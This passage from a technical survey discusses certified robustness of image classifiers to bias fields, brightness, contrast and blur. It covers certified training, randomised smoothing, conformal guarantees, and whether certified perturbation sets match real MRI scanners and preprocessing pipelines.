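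That leaves percentages and steps out of 255 as the obvious readings. The competition benchmark's $\epsilon = 0.06$ comes from the same paper as ROBNET's ranges, *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, but it doesn't show which reading is right. It would be 6 in percentages and about 15 in steps, and both are within the range tested. At $\epsilon = 40$, a mid-grey pixel at the centre could change by 23 steps if $\epsilon$ is in steps and by 60 steps if it is a percentage. The comparison between the two variants holds on either reading because both were tested on the same fields.

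### Zeros from the verifier

A network with a certified accuracy of 0.0% may still classify many pictures correctly under every allowed bias field. At $\epsilon = 40$, the ordinary scan network's true accuracy under the worst field could lie anywhere from 0% to 97.8%. Henriksen and Lomuscio computed the certified figures with the symbolic bounds from training and mention no splitting afterwards. Without splitting, such bounds can be extremely loose on an ordinary network, as they were in Mohapatra and colleagues' rotation experiments.

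The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the variants. Certifying both with symbolic bounds helps the interval-trained networks, since interval bounds would have certified fewer pictures. But the symbolic variant also trains its networks on those same bounds, so some of its 52-point lead on the scans may come from networks that are easier to bound rather than more robust. A complete verifier, or an attack that searches the sixteen coefficients, would help separate the two effects. The symbolic variant's lead in ordinary accuracy, 97.4% against 87.4%, doesn't depend on any verifier.

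A network that is easy to bound is still valuable to someone who needs a certificate. Barring rounding errors and software bugs, the 96.6% is a proven lower bound under the stated fields, and splitting could only raise it.

### When tighter bounds train worse

The symbolic variant's success is surprising given research on pixel noise, where Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with loose interval bounds. One explanation they cite from earlier work is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Another is that interval training, unlike other methods, produces networks whose bounds stay tight from layer to layer.

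Intervals describe a pixel-norm ball exactly, because it is a box, and lose information only inside the network, but with a bias field they lose the link between pixels before the classifier's first layer. On the smaller reading of $\epsilon = 40$, the inner bounds then allow a mid-grey pixel to vary independently by 23 steps. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, pure interval training for CIFAR-10 reaches only 35.28% certified accuracy against noise of 8 steps. This would explain why the interval variant falls behind as the range grows. At $\epsilon = 1$ the loss matters less, and on the scans the interval variant was slightly ahead.

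The best recent methods for pixel noise combine a low estimate of the worst loss with a high one. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, starts from an attack-resistant network like the one that α,β-CROWN couldn't certify. It trains a second network to match the first network's class probabilities on clean pictures even when the second is shown attacked versions, and adds an interval bound to the loss. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training. The table compares AD-CERT with pure interval training.

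| Pictures and noise radius | Interval: ordinary accuracy | Interval: certified | AD-CERT: ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The weight on the interval bound matters more here than $\kappa$ did in ROBNET. On TinyImageNet, lowering this weight raised ordinary accuracy and, at first, certified accuracy. But below a certain weight, the verifier could certify far fewer images.

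Melis and colleagues consider only maximum-norm balls, which they describe as standard in certified training. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes of colour, style, texture or background, and certifies how far each change can go before the prediction might flip. A text prompt doesn't specify a pixel operation as a bias field's formula does, so these certificates cover a different kind of perturbation set. ROBNET (2023) is still the clearest example of certified training for bias fields, though newer methods may exist.

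The newer training methods could in principle be used for bias fields, since the transform layer provides the box of inputs they expect. An attack could search the sixteen coefficients for a harmful field, and forward symbolic bounds could replace the intervals in the other half of the loss. The symbolic variant's certified accuracy on photographs at $\epsilon = 40$ is still 10 to 14 points below its ordinary accuracy for weightings $\kappa$ between 1 and 4, so such a method has room to improve on it.

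## Certificates that only query the classifier

Certified training changes a network so that a verifier can bound its outputs. Another approach runs the network on many altered images and draws a conclusion from its predictions, without looking inside it. This approach doesn't have to bound any neurons, so it works for any architecture, including vision transformers. But a finite number of tests can't prove robustness by itself, so each method either changes the classifier or makes an assumption about it.

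### Voting over brightness levels

Randomised smoothing turns the original classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of a picture and returns the most common answer.

The usual version adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and certifies a Euclidean ball around the picture. This certificate is nearly useless for lighting changes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the base classifier is right on 99% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is then 1.16, by the formula below. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a brightness shift of only 0.003, less than one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, reaches that radius.

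*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to the perturbation's parameters instead. For brightness, the smoothed classifier repeatedly draws a single random number, adds it to every pixel and runs the base classifier, so the number of pixels no longer matters.

### The radius for a brightness shift

Let the random shift $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier answers A on $x_0 + \varepsilon\mathbf{1}$. Suppose a lighting change brightens the picture by $\beta$ before the smoothed classifier receives it. The randomly shifted copies become $x_0 + (\beta + \varepsilon)\mathbf{1}$. They lie on the same line of pictures as before, but their total shifts now centre on $\beta$. A certificate must bound how far this change can lower class A's share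 of the vote.

All we know about the base classifier is that the shifts on which it answers A had a total probability of $p_A$. In the worst case, these are the shifts that lose the most probability when the centre moves. For a total shift $t$, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\beta t - \beta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For positive $\beta$ this grows with $t$, so in the worst case the base classifier answers A below some cut-off $c$ and nowhere above it. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the cut-off satisfies $\Phi(c/\sigma) = p_A$, so $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. After the shift, class A's share is at least

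$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \beta}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\beta < c$. Darkening works the same way, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p_A$ at least 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.326 and the radius is about 0.465, or 119 steps out of 255.

The exact value of $p_A$ is unknown, so the verifier estimates a lower bound by sampling. If all $n$ sampled copies receive the answer A, then $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence. Establishing a bound of 0.99 takes 688 samples, all with the answer A. The bound rises slowly after that. With 100,000 such samples it reaches 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.81\sigma$. The two-pixel network from the first section withstands brightness shifts of any size, but with $\sigma = 1$, 100,000 samples would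 certify it only up to 3.81.

The same limit explains a result in *TSS* on certifying ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels. With noise of 20 pixels, 100,000 votes can certify shifts of at most 76 pixels, and Li and colleagues certified 0.0% of the pictures. With noise of 30 pixels, the limit is 114 pixels, and they certified 50.0%.

### Two changes must combine into one

The proof depends on a property of brightness: shifting a picture by $\beta$ and then by $\varepsilon$ gives the same picture as shifting it once by $\beta + \varepsilon$. For a general operation $g$, the condition is

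$$g\big(g(x, \alpha), \beta\big) = g(x, \gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not on the picture. Li and colleagues call such operations resolvable. If the condition fails, the votes on an altered picture come from a new family of pictures, and the original votes carry no information about them.

| Operation | Result of applying it twice | Combines? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $x + \beta$ | $x + \beta_1 + \beta_2$ | yes |
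| Contrast, $e^k x$ | $e^{k_1 + k_2}\,x$ | yes |
| Gamma correction, $x^\gamma$ | $x^{\gamma_1\gamma_2}$ | yes |
| Gaussian blur | a Gaussian blur whose squared radius is the sum | yes |
| Brightness with clipping | can erase differences between pixels | no |
| Polynomial bias field of order three | a field of order up to six | no |
| Exponential of a polynomial | the exponential of the summed polynomials | yes |

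Contrast gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the noise should therefore be added to the log-gain $k$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certificate covers gains from 0.63 to 1.59.

Contrast and brightness together are harder. *TSS* defines the joint change as $e^k(x + b)$, and applying it twice gives

$$e^{k_1 + k_2}\big(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1} b_2\big).$$

The two changes combine, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift, so the parameters don't simply add. Li and colleagues allow for this by lowering the vote share before they compute the radius. For $k = -0.2$, which reduces contrast by 18%, a guaranteed share of 0.99 becomes 0.965.

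Clipping breaks the condition. Brightening pixels of 0.8 and 0.9 by 0.3 turns both into 1, and darkening them by 0.3 then makes both 0.7, which no single shift of the original pixels can do. *TSS* leaves clipping out, so its certificates have the same gap as those for an unclipped transform layer. At a shift of 0.4, the gap affects every picture with pixel values above 0.6. Gamma correction needs no clipping, because a positive power of a number between 0 and 1 stays in that range.

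### Bias fields in logarithms

A polynomial bias field fails the condition because multiplying two such fields raises the order. For example, $(1 + 0.1u^3)^2$ contains the term $0.01u^6$, which no third-order field has. If the gain is instead the exponential of a third-order polynomial, the sixteen coefficients of two fields add exactly, and the brightness proof carries over. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on coefficient $a_i$, the certificate covers every field with

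$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 < \Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2.$$

In the 2022 competition, the constant coefficient could vary by 0.06 and each of the others by 0.004. If every $\sigma_i$ is slightly more than 1.72 times its coefficient's range, the sum at the corners of the box stays below $2.326^2$, so a vote share of 0.99 is enough to certify the whole range. The noise would be about 0.10 on the constant coefficient and 0.007 on the others. A base classifier would have to classify images correctly under random shading of roughly 10%, which seems a modest requirement.

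These numbers limit the logarithm of the gain, so the gain at the far corner could vary between 0.89 and 1.13 instead of between 0.88 and 1.12. The amount of shading is almost the same, but the fields differ, and a certificate for one family doesn't cover the other. The exponential form is awkward for a deterministic verifier but closer to practice in MRI, where N4 also works with the logarithm of the field.

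Neither *TSS* nor its best-known extension, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), certifies classifiers against bias fields. Another paper may contain such a certificate, but the main obstacle seems to be that few people have tried, not that the mathematics is difficult.

### Operations that don't combine

Rotating an image by 15° twice isn't quite the same as rotating it by 30°, because the software interpolates twice. So for rotation, Li and colleagues return to independent pixel noise. They rotate the image by many sampled angles and certify a Euclidean ball around each result. If every permitted angle produces an image inside one of the balls, the whole range is certified. To check this, they calculate a limit on how much the pixel values can change between two sampled angles. This limit depends on the image and not on the classifier.

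This method works for any change that is continuous in its parameters, so it could also handle clipped brightness. Clipping never moves two pictures further apart, so a ball of radius 1.16 would still cover brightness shifts of 0.003 on either side of each sampled level. About 134 levels would then cover shifts from −0.4 to 0.4 on a 224 by 224 colour image. However, this radius requires pixel noise of 0.5, and with that much noise the ImageNet model for rotation classified only 46.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. A bias field with sixteen coefficients could also require an unmanageable number of sampled points.

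*GSmooth* takes a different route for changes such as zoom blur. It trains a second network to imitate the change in the form

$$\tau(\theta, x) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the parameters, $F_2$ encodes the picture, and $H$ turns their sum back into a picture. Extra noise at the sum makes the combined operation satisfy a condition like the one above. On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of pictures against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur, for which earlier methods had no certificates at all. The certified radius shrinks with the imitation's error, so a certificate for the real blur needs a reliable limit on that error over the whole range.

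A polynomial bias field would not need to be approximated. If $F_1$ is the logarithm of the gain, $F_2$ is the logarithm of the pixel values and $H$ is the exponential, the form is exact wherever the pixels aren't black and the gain is positive. The extra noise would then multiply each pixel by its own random factor.

### Brightness and contrast on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with randomly altered images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 74.4% of the pictures correctly, but random brightness shifts of up to 0.4 reduced this to 19.6%. The smoothed classifier got 72.2% right without any shift and had a certified accuracy of 70.0% for all shifts of up to 0.4. The strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to 70.4%, so only 0.4% of the pictures were classified correctly under attack but not certified. Since the noise level was also 0.4, a certificate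 required the base classifier to be right on just over 84% of the brightened copies.

When contrast and brightness both varied by up to 40%, certified accuracy was 61.4% and accuracy under attack was 68.4%. The result is probably looser because of the allowance for rescaled brightness.

*GSmooth* used only handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel images, so the ImageNet comparison comes from *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023). That paper tested its own method alongside *TSS* and what appears to be *GSmooth*. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, again with a ResNet-50.

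| Change | Range | TSS | GSmooth | General Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 68 | 67 | 69 |
| Contrast | gain 0.6 to 1.4 | not given | 67 | 68 |
| Translation | −56 to 56 pixels | 28 | 45 | 49 |

Certified accuracy for brightness changes has barely improved since 2021, and it can't rise much while smoothed ResNet-50s classify only about 72% of unaltered images correctly. Improving the base classifier would probably help more than improving the theorem. *General Lipschitz* extends the range of operations, with a certified accuracy of 66% for gamma values between 1 and 2. Where no exact formula exists, it estimates numerically how fast the vote share can change. The certificate then depends on the accuracy of this estimate as well as on the sampled votes.

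*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes better confidence intervals for the vote shares, tested with pixel noise and 10,000 votes per image. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes the vote over synthesised views of radar images instead of noisy copies, and reports higher accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images.

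### The smoothed classifier and the original

*Position* (2025) notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier can still fail inside the certified range. Suppose it misclassifies a picture whenever the brightness shift lies between 0.100 and 0.105, and is right otherwise. With $\sigma = 0.2$, fewer than 1% of the random shifts fall in that interval, so the vote share exceeds 0.99 and the certificate covers every shift up to 0.465. If a hospital used the base classifier alone, the certificate would not protect it from the error at a shift of 0.102. A deterministic verifier would not certify the base classifier, and with enough splitting it would find the failure.

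The certificate also applies only to the exact majority, which would take infinitely many votes to compute. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the guaranteed share for class A is 63% at a shift of 0.4 but only 51% at 0.46. If the share is as low as 51%, a vote with 1,000 copies would go wrong about one time in four. A product therefore needs many votes for each picture, or a certified range somewhat wider than the changes it will have to handle.

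The sampling adds a small risk of error to each certificate. *TSS* sets this risk at 0.1% per picture, so the expected number of wrong certificates in a test of 500 pictures is at most 0.5. A comparison with brightness certificates from VeeP, the deterministic method that predicts how large each piece should be, shows the advantage smoothing offers in exchange for this risk.

| | VeeP on AlexNet | TSS on ResNet-50 |
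|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | the original | the smoothed one |
| Kind of guarantee | proof | 99.9% confidence |
| Brightness range | 92% of an average target of 0.42, in one direction | 0.4 in both directions |
| Average time per picture | 130 minutes on eight graphics processors | 45 seconds on one |
| Runs of the network for each later prediction | 1 | many |

The networks and pictures differ, but that can't explain such a large difference in time. Other comparisons are less fair than they look. On handwritten digits, *TSS* reports 97.6% for contrast and brightness changes of up to 50%, against at most 74% for Semantify-NN with a contrast range of 5%. But Semantify-NN's changes include clipping, and its certificates apply to the original classifier.

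### A limit on how fast the answer changes

GeoRobust, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the worst geometric changes for ImageNet models, queries the original classifier instead of smoothing it. Its guarantee assumes a Lipschitz limit $L$ on how fast the network's output changes with the transformation's parameters. If the margin is 0.8 at a rotation of 10° and can't change by more than 0.4 per degree, the classifier can't fail between 8° and 12°. With enough tested angles, such intervals cover the whole range.

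The guarantee depends on $L$, which queries alone can't establish. The classifier above, with its narrow failure between 0.100 and 0.105, would pass a test at every multiple of 0.01 except 0.1 itself. One could calculate a safe limit on $L$ from the network's weights, but multiplying the limits of fifty layers usually gives a number far too large to use. The steepest change seen in the queries gives a more practical estimate, but the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. A search that keeps refining the whole range will eventually come arbitrarily close to the worst case, but without a known $L$ there is no way to tell how close it is.

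Smoothing avoids this difficulty by constructing a classifier whose sensitivity to brightness has a known limit. By the brightness formula, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of brightness, for any base classifier.

### Guarantees for random shading

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, study segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as lung or background. They define an altered picture as

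$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\, n_i,$$

where the $n_i$ are fixed images and each $\lambda_i$ has a permitted range. The experiments cover street scenes and medical scans. The definition allows intensity changes, because the $n_i$ could be the columns of the brightness or bias-field layers described earlier.

The method, conformal inference, draws random values of $\lambda$ and gives each altered picture a score for how far the network's outputs stray from a reference region. The largest of 6,905 scores, for example, is a threshold that at least 99.9% of further random alterations will respect, with 99.9% confidence. Hashemi and colleagues enlarge the reference region by such a threshold and then check whether each pixel's label stays the same throughout it. (Their "clipping block" acts on the network's outputs, not on pixel values.)

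This guarantee applies to the original network, and the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the network's size. But it covers alterations drawn from a chosen distribution, not the worst possible alteration. If shading from a particular scanner coil falls in the remaining 0.1%, the network may mislabel every scan from that coil.

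## Whether the certified set covers real scanners and real light

A certificate covers a set of altered images that a researcher has defined with a formula. A hospital wants to know whether the classifier will keep giving the right answer when the scanner, the coil or the software changes. Getting from the certificate to that conclusion takes five assumptions:

1. The real change belongs to the family of changes that the formula describes.
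2. The coefficient ranges are wide enough to include it.
3. The correct answer is the same for every image in the set.
4. The network that the verifier analysed is the one the hospital runs.
5. The images with certificates are a fair sample of the images to come.

If any of these is false, the proof can be valid and the classifier still unsafe.

### Real fields and low-order polynomials

MRI researchers have modelled shading with polynomials since the 1990s, and TorchIO's simulator follows a model from 1999. A simple case with a known formula gives an idea of how well a polynomial fits. A flat circular receiving coil of radius $R$ picks up tissue at depth $d$, straight in front of its centre, with a sensitivity proportional to

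$$\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{R^2}\right)^{-3/2}.$$

The sensitivity falls to 35% of its maximum at depth $R$ and to 9% at depth $2R$. A cubic polynomial can fit this curve to within about 0.5% of the maximum down to depth $R$, and to within 5% down to depth $2R$. So a cubic describes a moderate fall-off well but a steep one only roughly. It will probably fit worse at 7 tesla, where interference creates bright and dark patches.

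Low-order polynomials can't fit shadows with sharp edges. For example, if an arm blocks half the light, the gain can drop from 1 to 0.5 between two neighbouring pixels. A low-order polynomial gives those pixels almost the same gain, so it is wrong by about 0.25 or more on at least one of them.

It is better to give the shadow its own formula than to raise the order. If $M$ is an image with 1 inside the shadow and 0 outside, a shadow of depth $d$ produces

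$$x' = x_0 - d\,(x_0 \odot M),$$

which is a linear layer with one parameter. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a vertical edge can fall between pixels in only 31 places, so 31 runs would cover every depth at every position. Slanted and curved edges would need many more.

A verifier can only check changes that someone has written as a formula, and no list of formulas will ever be complete. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem that lacks a formal description. Finding the changes missing from the list requires tests on real images.

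### Published ranges and measured shading

The published definition limits left-to-right shading to $\epsilon/5$, so covering the 10–20% differences common in MRI would require an $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, the set includes an all-black image. The largest $\epsilon$ that Henriksen and Lomuscio tested allows a difference of 8 percentage points if their $\epsilon$ is a percentage, but only 3 if it is in units of 1/255.

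Widening only the uneven coefficients causes a different problem. Three of them control left-to-right shading, so each must reach about 0.067 to produce a 20% difference. If all fifteen get that range, together they can change the gain in the far corner by 1, enough to turn that corner black or double its brightness. Capping the gain at every pixel would avoid this.

One argument for the narrow ranges is that classifiers often receive scans that N4 or another program has already corrected, so they only have to withstand the remaining shading. That remainder is hard to measure. Scanning a uniform object, such as a bottle of liquid, shows the scanner's own field, but a patient's body alters that field.

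Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, faced the same lack of measurements when building a benchmark of artificially degraded brain scans. They wanted severity levels that matched the variation between real sites, but found few quantitative studies of it and no easy way to translate it into the parameters of a formula. So they chose the levels by looking at many examples and drawing on their experience with multi-site studies. For now, neither verifiers nor testers can show that their ranges match the variation real scanners produce.

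### When the correct answer changes

A range can also be too wide. In the haze formula that Paterson and colleagues use, full strength, which is 1, turns every picture into the same solid colour. Both of their convolutional speed-sign networks put this blank picture in one particular class, so pictures of that class appear almost immune to haze. A certificate for one of these pictures at every strength up to 1 would be valid, but it would also cover the blank picture, which shows no sign.

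Clipping can remove information even when the shading is mild. For example, a bright lesion might have a value of 0.95 in tissue with a value of 0.90, near the corner where the 2022 benchmark allows a gain of 1.12. That gain raises the values to 1.064 and 1.008, which would still distinguish the lesion from the tissue, but clipping sets both to 1 and the lesion disappears. It is then no longer obvious that the diagnosis should stay the same.

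A large, diffuse abnormality is harder to classify because it can look like shading. If a disease darkens tissue gradually across a region, a shaded scan of a healthy patient could be identical to an unshaded scan of a sick one, and no classifier could label both correctly.

A practical way to check whether the range is too wide is to show an expert the most strongly altered images. Boone and colleagues report that a trained reader can still outline white-matter lesions (bright patches linked to ageing and vascular disease) at the highest of their five noise levels. On the same example slice, the network marked no lesions beyond the second level. The correct answer has not changed in that case, so the network is wrong. If the reader hesitates, the range is too wide for that image. With one parameter there are only a few images to check, but a box of sixteen coefficients has 65,536 corners,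 so a reader could check only some of them.

### The software between the scanner and the classifier

Verification papers usually analyse the network alone, but a scan passes through other software before it reaches the network. Boone and colleagues' pipeline is typical. It corrects the bias field with N4, resamples the scan to a standard resolution and then normalises each scan separately, using

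$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the scan's values and $s$ their standard deviation.

This normalisation cancels any uniform change of contrast or brightness. If $x' = c\,x + b$ with $c > 0$, the mean becomes $cm + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $cs$, so

$$\frac{x'_i - (cm + b)}{cs} = \frac{x_i - m}{s}.$$

Apart from the effects of clipping, a classifier behind such a step is robust to every uniform brightness shift, and no verifier is needed to show this. In a multiplicative bias field, the constant coefficient has by far the widest range, but after this step its value doesn't matter by itself. Only the ratios of the other fifteen coefficients to it matter.

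Uneven shading remains but is weaker. A mild bias field changed the earlier four-pixel row from $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.2075, 0.41, 0.6075, 0.8)$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row, normalised | −1.342 | −0.447 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| Shaded row, normalised | −1.353 | −0.436 | 0.459 | 1.330 |

The largest change is 0.011, compared with 0.045 under the original mean and standard deviation, so recomputing them removes about three quarters of the change. But it also changes the fourth pixel, which the field had not affected. A certificate for the network alone therefore covers images that the deployed network never receives and omits some that it does receive.

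The best remedy is to include the preprocessing software in the transform network where possible. Resizing by a fixed rule is linear, so it is easy to add. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the coefficients, so a verifier would need linear bounds on that function too. N4 bias-field correction is too complicated to write as a ReLU network, so the realistic choice is to start after the correction and certify against the remaining shading.

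An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so saving a shaded picture rounds each value by up to half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The saved picture is therefore almost never exactly the original multiplied by a polynomial field, and the certificate, read strictly, does not cover it. To include it, the certified set must allow a little independent noise in each pixel as well as the shading.

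### Two certificates don't add up to one

Separate certificates for brightness and for noise don't cover a picture with both changes. The two-pixel network from the first section shows why. On the plain grey picture $(0, 0)$, it withstands brightness shifts of any size, with a margin of at least $7/6$, and pixel noise of radius 1, with a margin of at least 0.5.

Now darken the picture by $2/3$ and add noise of $(1, -1)$. The result is $(1/3, -5/3)$, which gives

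$$z_1 = \tfrac13 - \tfrac56 + \tfrac12 = 0, \qquad z_2 = \tfrac13 + \tfrac56 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac53.$$

Class A scores 1.5 and class B scores about 1.67, so the network misclassifies the picture. Both certificates are still correct. The noise certificate covers only noise around the grey picture, not around the darkened one.

A joint certificate has to search over both changes together. With unlimited brightness shifts and noise of radius $r$, the smallest margin works out as

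$$1.5 - \frac{4r + 1}{3},$$

which is positive for $r$ below 0.875. For noise alone, the limit is 1.5. Allowing for brightness costs this network over 40% of its tolerance to noise.

A joint search is rarely practical on a real image. A method that needs less computation starts from the brightness certificate and bounds how far noise could lower the margin at any brightness. In the example, noise moves each hidden sum by at most $1.5r$, so the margin falls by at most $3r$, and $7/6 - 3r$ is positive for $r$ up to about 0.38. This is less than half the true limit of 0.875. For rounding, where $r$ is only 0.002, such a loose bound might be good enough on a network with a large margin, although bounds of this kind grow quickly with depth.

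*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies formal methods to an image classifier under development at Airbus, with noise, brightness and contrast as the perturbations. Combinations matter here because all three can affect a taxiing aircraft's camera at once.

### Tested images and future ones

Each certificate covers one image, so certified accuracy is only a sample estimate of how the classifier would do on future images. Even if the 72 images in the 2022 bias-field benchmark were a random sample, the 69 certificates would be compatible with a true share of certifiable images from 88% to 99%. With 20 images per setting, as in the tests by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, even a perfect score would be compatible with failures on up to 14% of images.

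Medical datasets can contain fewer independent examples than images. Henriksen and Lomuscio's brain scan dataset has 7,023 two-dimensional slices, and if several come from one patient, they aren't independent evidence. A larger sample from the same hospital also wouldn't show whether the results hold at a different one.

One way round the problem is to run the verifier on each new scan as it arrives. Suppose the recorded scan is $r = b \odot f$, where $f$ is the unshaded scan and $b$ the bias field. If the certified set around $r$ includes $r / b$, the classifier gives the recorded scan the same answer as it would have given the clean one. The inverse of a polynomial isn't a polynomial, but for weak fields it comes close. For example,

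$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1u} \approx 1 - 0.1u + 0.01u^2 - 0.001u^3,$$

with an error of at most 0.0001 for $u$ between 0 and 1. By the formula for ROBNET's training cost, a single symbolic attempt on a ten-class network takes about as much computation as 45 ordinary predictions, which a hospital could afford. The certificate would show that shading hadn't affected the diagnosis. It couldn't show that the diagnosis was right, because nobody knows the correct label of a new scan. The coefficient of 0.1 is also 25 times larger than the 2022 benchmark allowed.

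### What DeepCert proved and what it tested

DeepCert, a tool by Paterson and colleagues, looks for the lowest strength of haze, contrast change or blur at which a classifier fails. It can test one strength at a time, or use Marabou to rule out failures at every strength from zero up to a limit.

DeepCert used the verifier Marabou only for haze, on 30 speed-sign images and 30 CIFAR-10 images, with two small ReLU networks for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 networks were less than 50% accurate. All the results for contrast and blur come from testing rather than formal verification, as do all the results for the convolutional networks, which reached 98–99% accuracy on the speed signs.

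On the speed signs, testing and verification found the same threshold for all 30 pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network classified one picture of a truck as a car at haze levels from 0.0723 to at least 0.15, as a truck again at 0.18 and 0.2, and as a bird at 0.365. Testing reported 0.365 as the first failure and missed the one at 0.0723, which Marabou found.

The cause is the search method in DeepCert's test, which starts at a strength of 0.5 and keeps halving the interval, moving up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one. This works if a network that has failed keeps failing as the haze thickens. Here the search would have found a failure at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, and then never looked below 0.25. The clean result on speed signs isn't strong evidence that testing is safe there, because agreement on 30 out of 30 pictures is compatible with disagreement on nearly 10% of all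 pictures.

A transform layer could have handled DeepCert's contrast change too. The formula is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5\,\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}\right),$$

which looks unsuitable because it divides by a term containing $\epsilon$. But with $c = 1/(1 - \epsilon)$ it becomes $\mathrm{clip}\big(0.5 + c\,(x - 0.5)\big)$, an ordinary contrast change around mid-grey that is linear in $c$ before clipping. Searching $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.5 is the same as searching $c$ from 1 to 2. Gaussian blur is harder because its weights depend on the width through an exponential. The blur certificates by Brückner and Lomuscio avoid this by fixing the kernel and varying only its strength.

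In the same tests, 3A was the most accurate speed-sign network on clear pictures, but it was less accurate than 3B once the haze passed about 0.7. 3B was also better under contrast changes. Another network performed fairly well under haze but badly under contrast changes. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle with a haze sensor could switch networks as conditions change. The sensor would also help to justify the haze range in a certificate, because it could detect haze thicker than the certificate covers.

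### Learning the set from data

If formulas describe real changes badly, one can learn the changes from examples. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a few latent variables $z$ into an image. In a conditional generator, the original picture is a further input, and the perturbation set is

$$S(x_0) = \{\, G(x_0, z) : \|z\| \le \rho \,\}.$$

Wong and Kolter (2021) learn such sets with a conditional variational autoencoder. They train it on pairs of images that show the same thing under different conditions, such as one room in two kinds of light. The network learns to reproduce the second image from the first plus a short code, which becomes $z$. Brückner and Lomuscio cite Mirman and colleagues (2021) and Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) for verification in the latent space of generative models.

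In verification, the generator replaces the transform layer. A bias-field layer is a single matrix and adds no relaxation error, but a generator has many layers, and relaxing them can loosen the bounds before they reach the classifier.

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. A generator trained on images from three scanners may be unable to reproduce the shading of a fourth, and the certificate would then not apply to that scanner. The generator may also produce images that no scanner would, and a counterexample among these may not matter. Missing images are usually handled by allowing some pixel noise around each generated image, wide enough to reach the real ones. This width has to come from data. If one measures how far 100 new images lie from their closest generated versions, the largest distance will cover at least 97% of future images from the same source,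 with 95% confidence. The proof is still exact for the enlarged set, but the claim that this set covers real images is statistical.

A more modest approach would learn only the field and leave the anatomy alone. One could scan a uniform object on many scanners, take the average field $F_0$ and the main ways $F_1, \dots, F_k$ in which the fields differ, and define

$$x' = x_0 \odot \Big(F_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j F_j\Big).$$

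This model is linear in $z$, so existing bias-field verifiers could use it by changing the columns of the matrix. The measured spread of each $z_j$ would also give the ranges, which are now chosen by judgement. The model would still leave out the part of the field that depends on the patient's body.

### ROOD-MRI

ROOD-MRI tests how much different changes to brain scans harm networks that outline the hippocampi (two small structures important for memory), the fluid-filled ventricles or white-matter lesions. It applies eleven kinds of change at five severities and scores the networks with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when a network's outline matches the reference exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

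The table shows how far the average score of a standard network, a residual U-Net, fell below its score on clean scans. The averages give more weight to milder severities. The clean scores were about 0.86 for hippocampi and lesions and 0.95 for ventricles.

| Change | Hippocampi | Ventricles | Lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Contrast expansion | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
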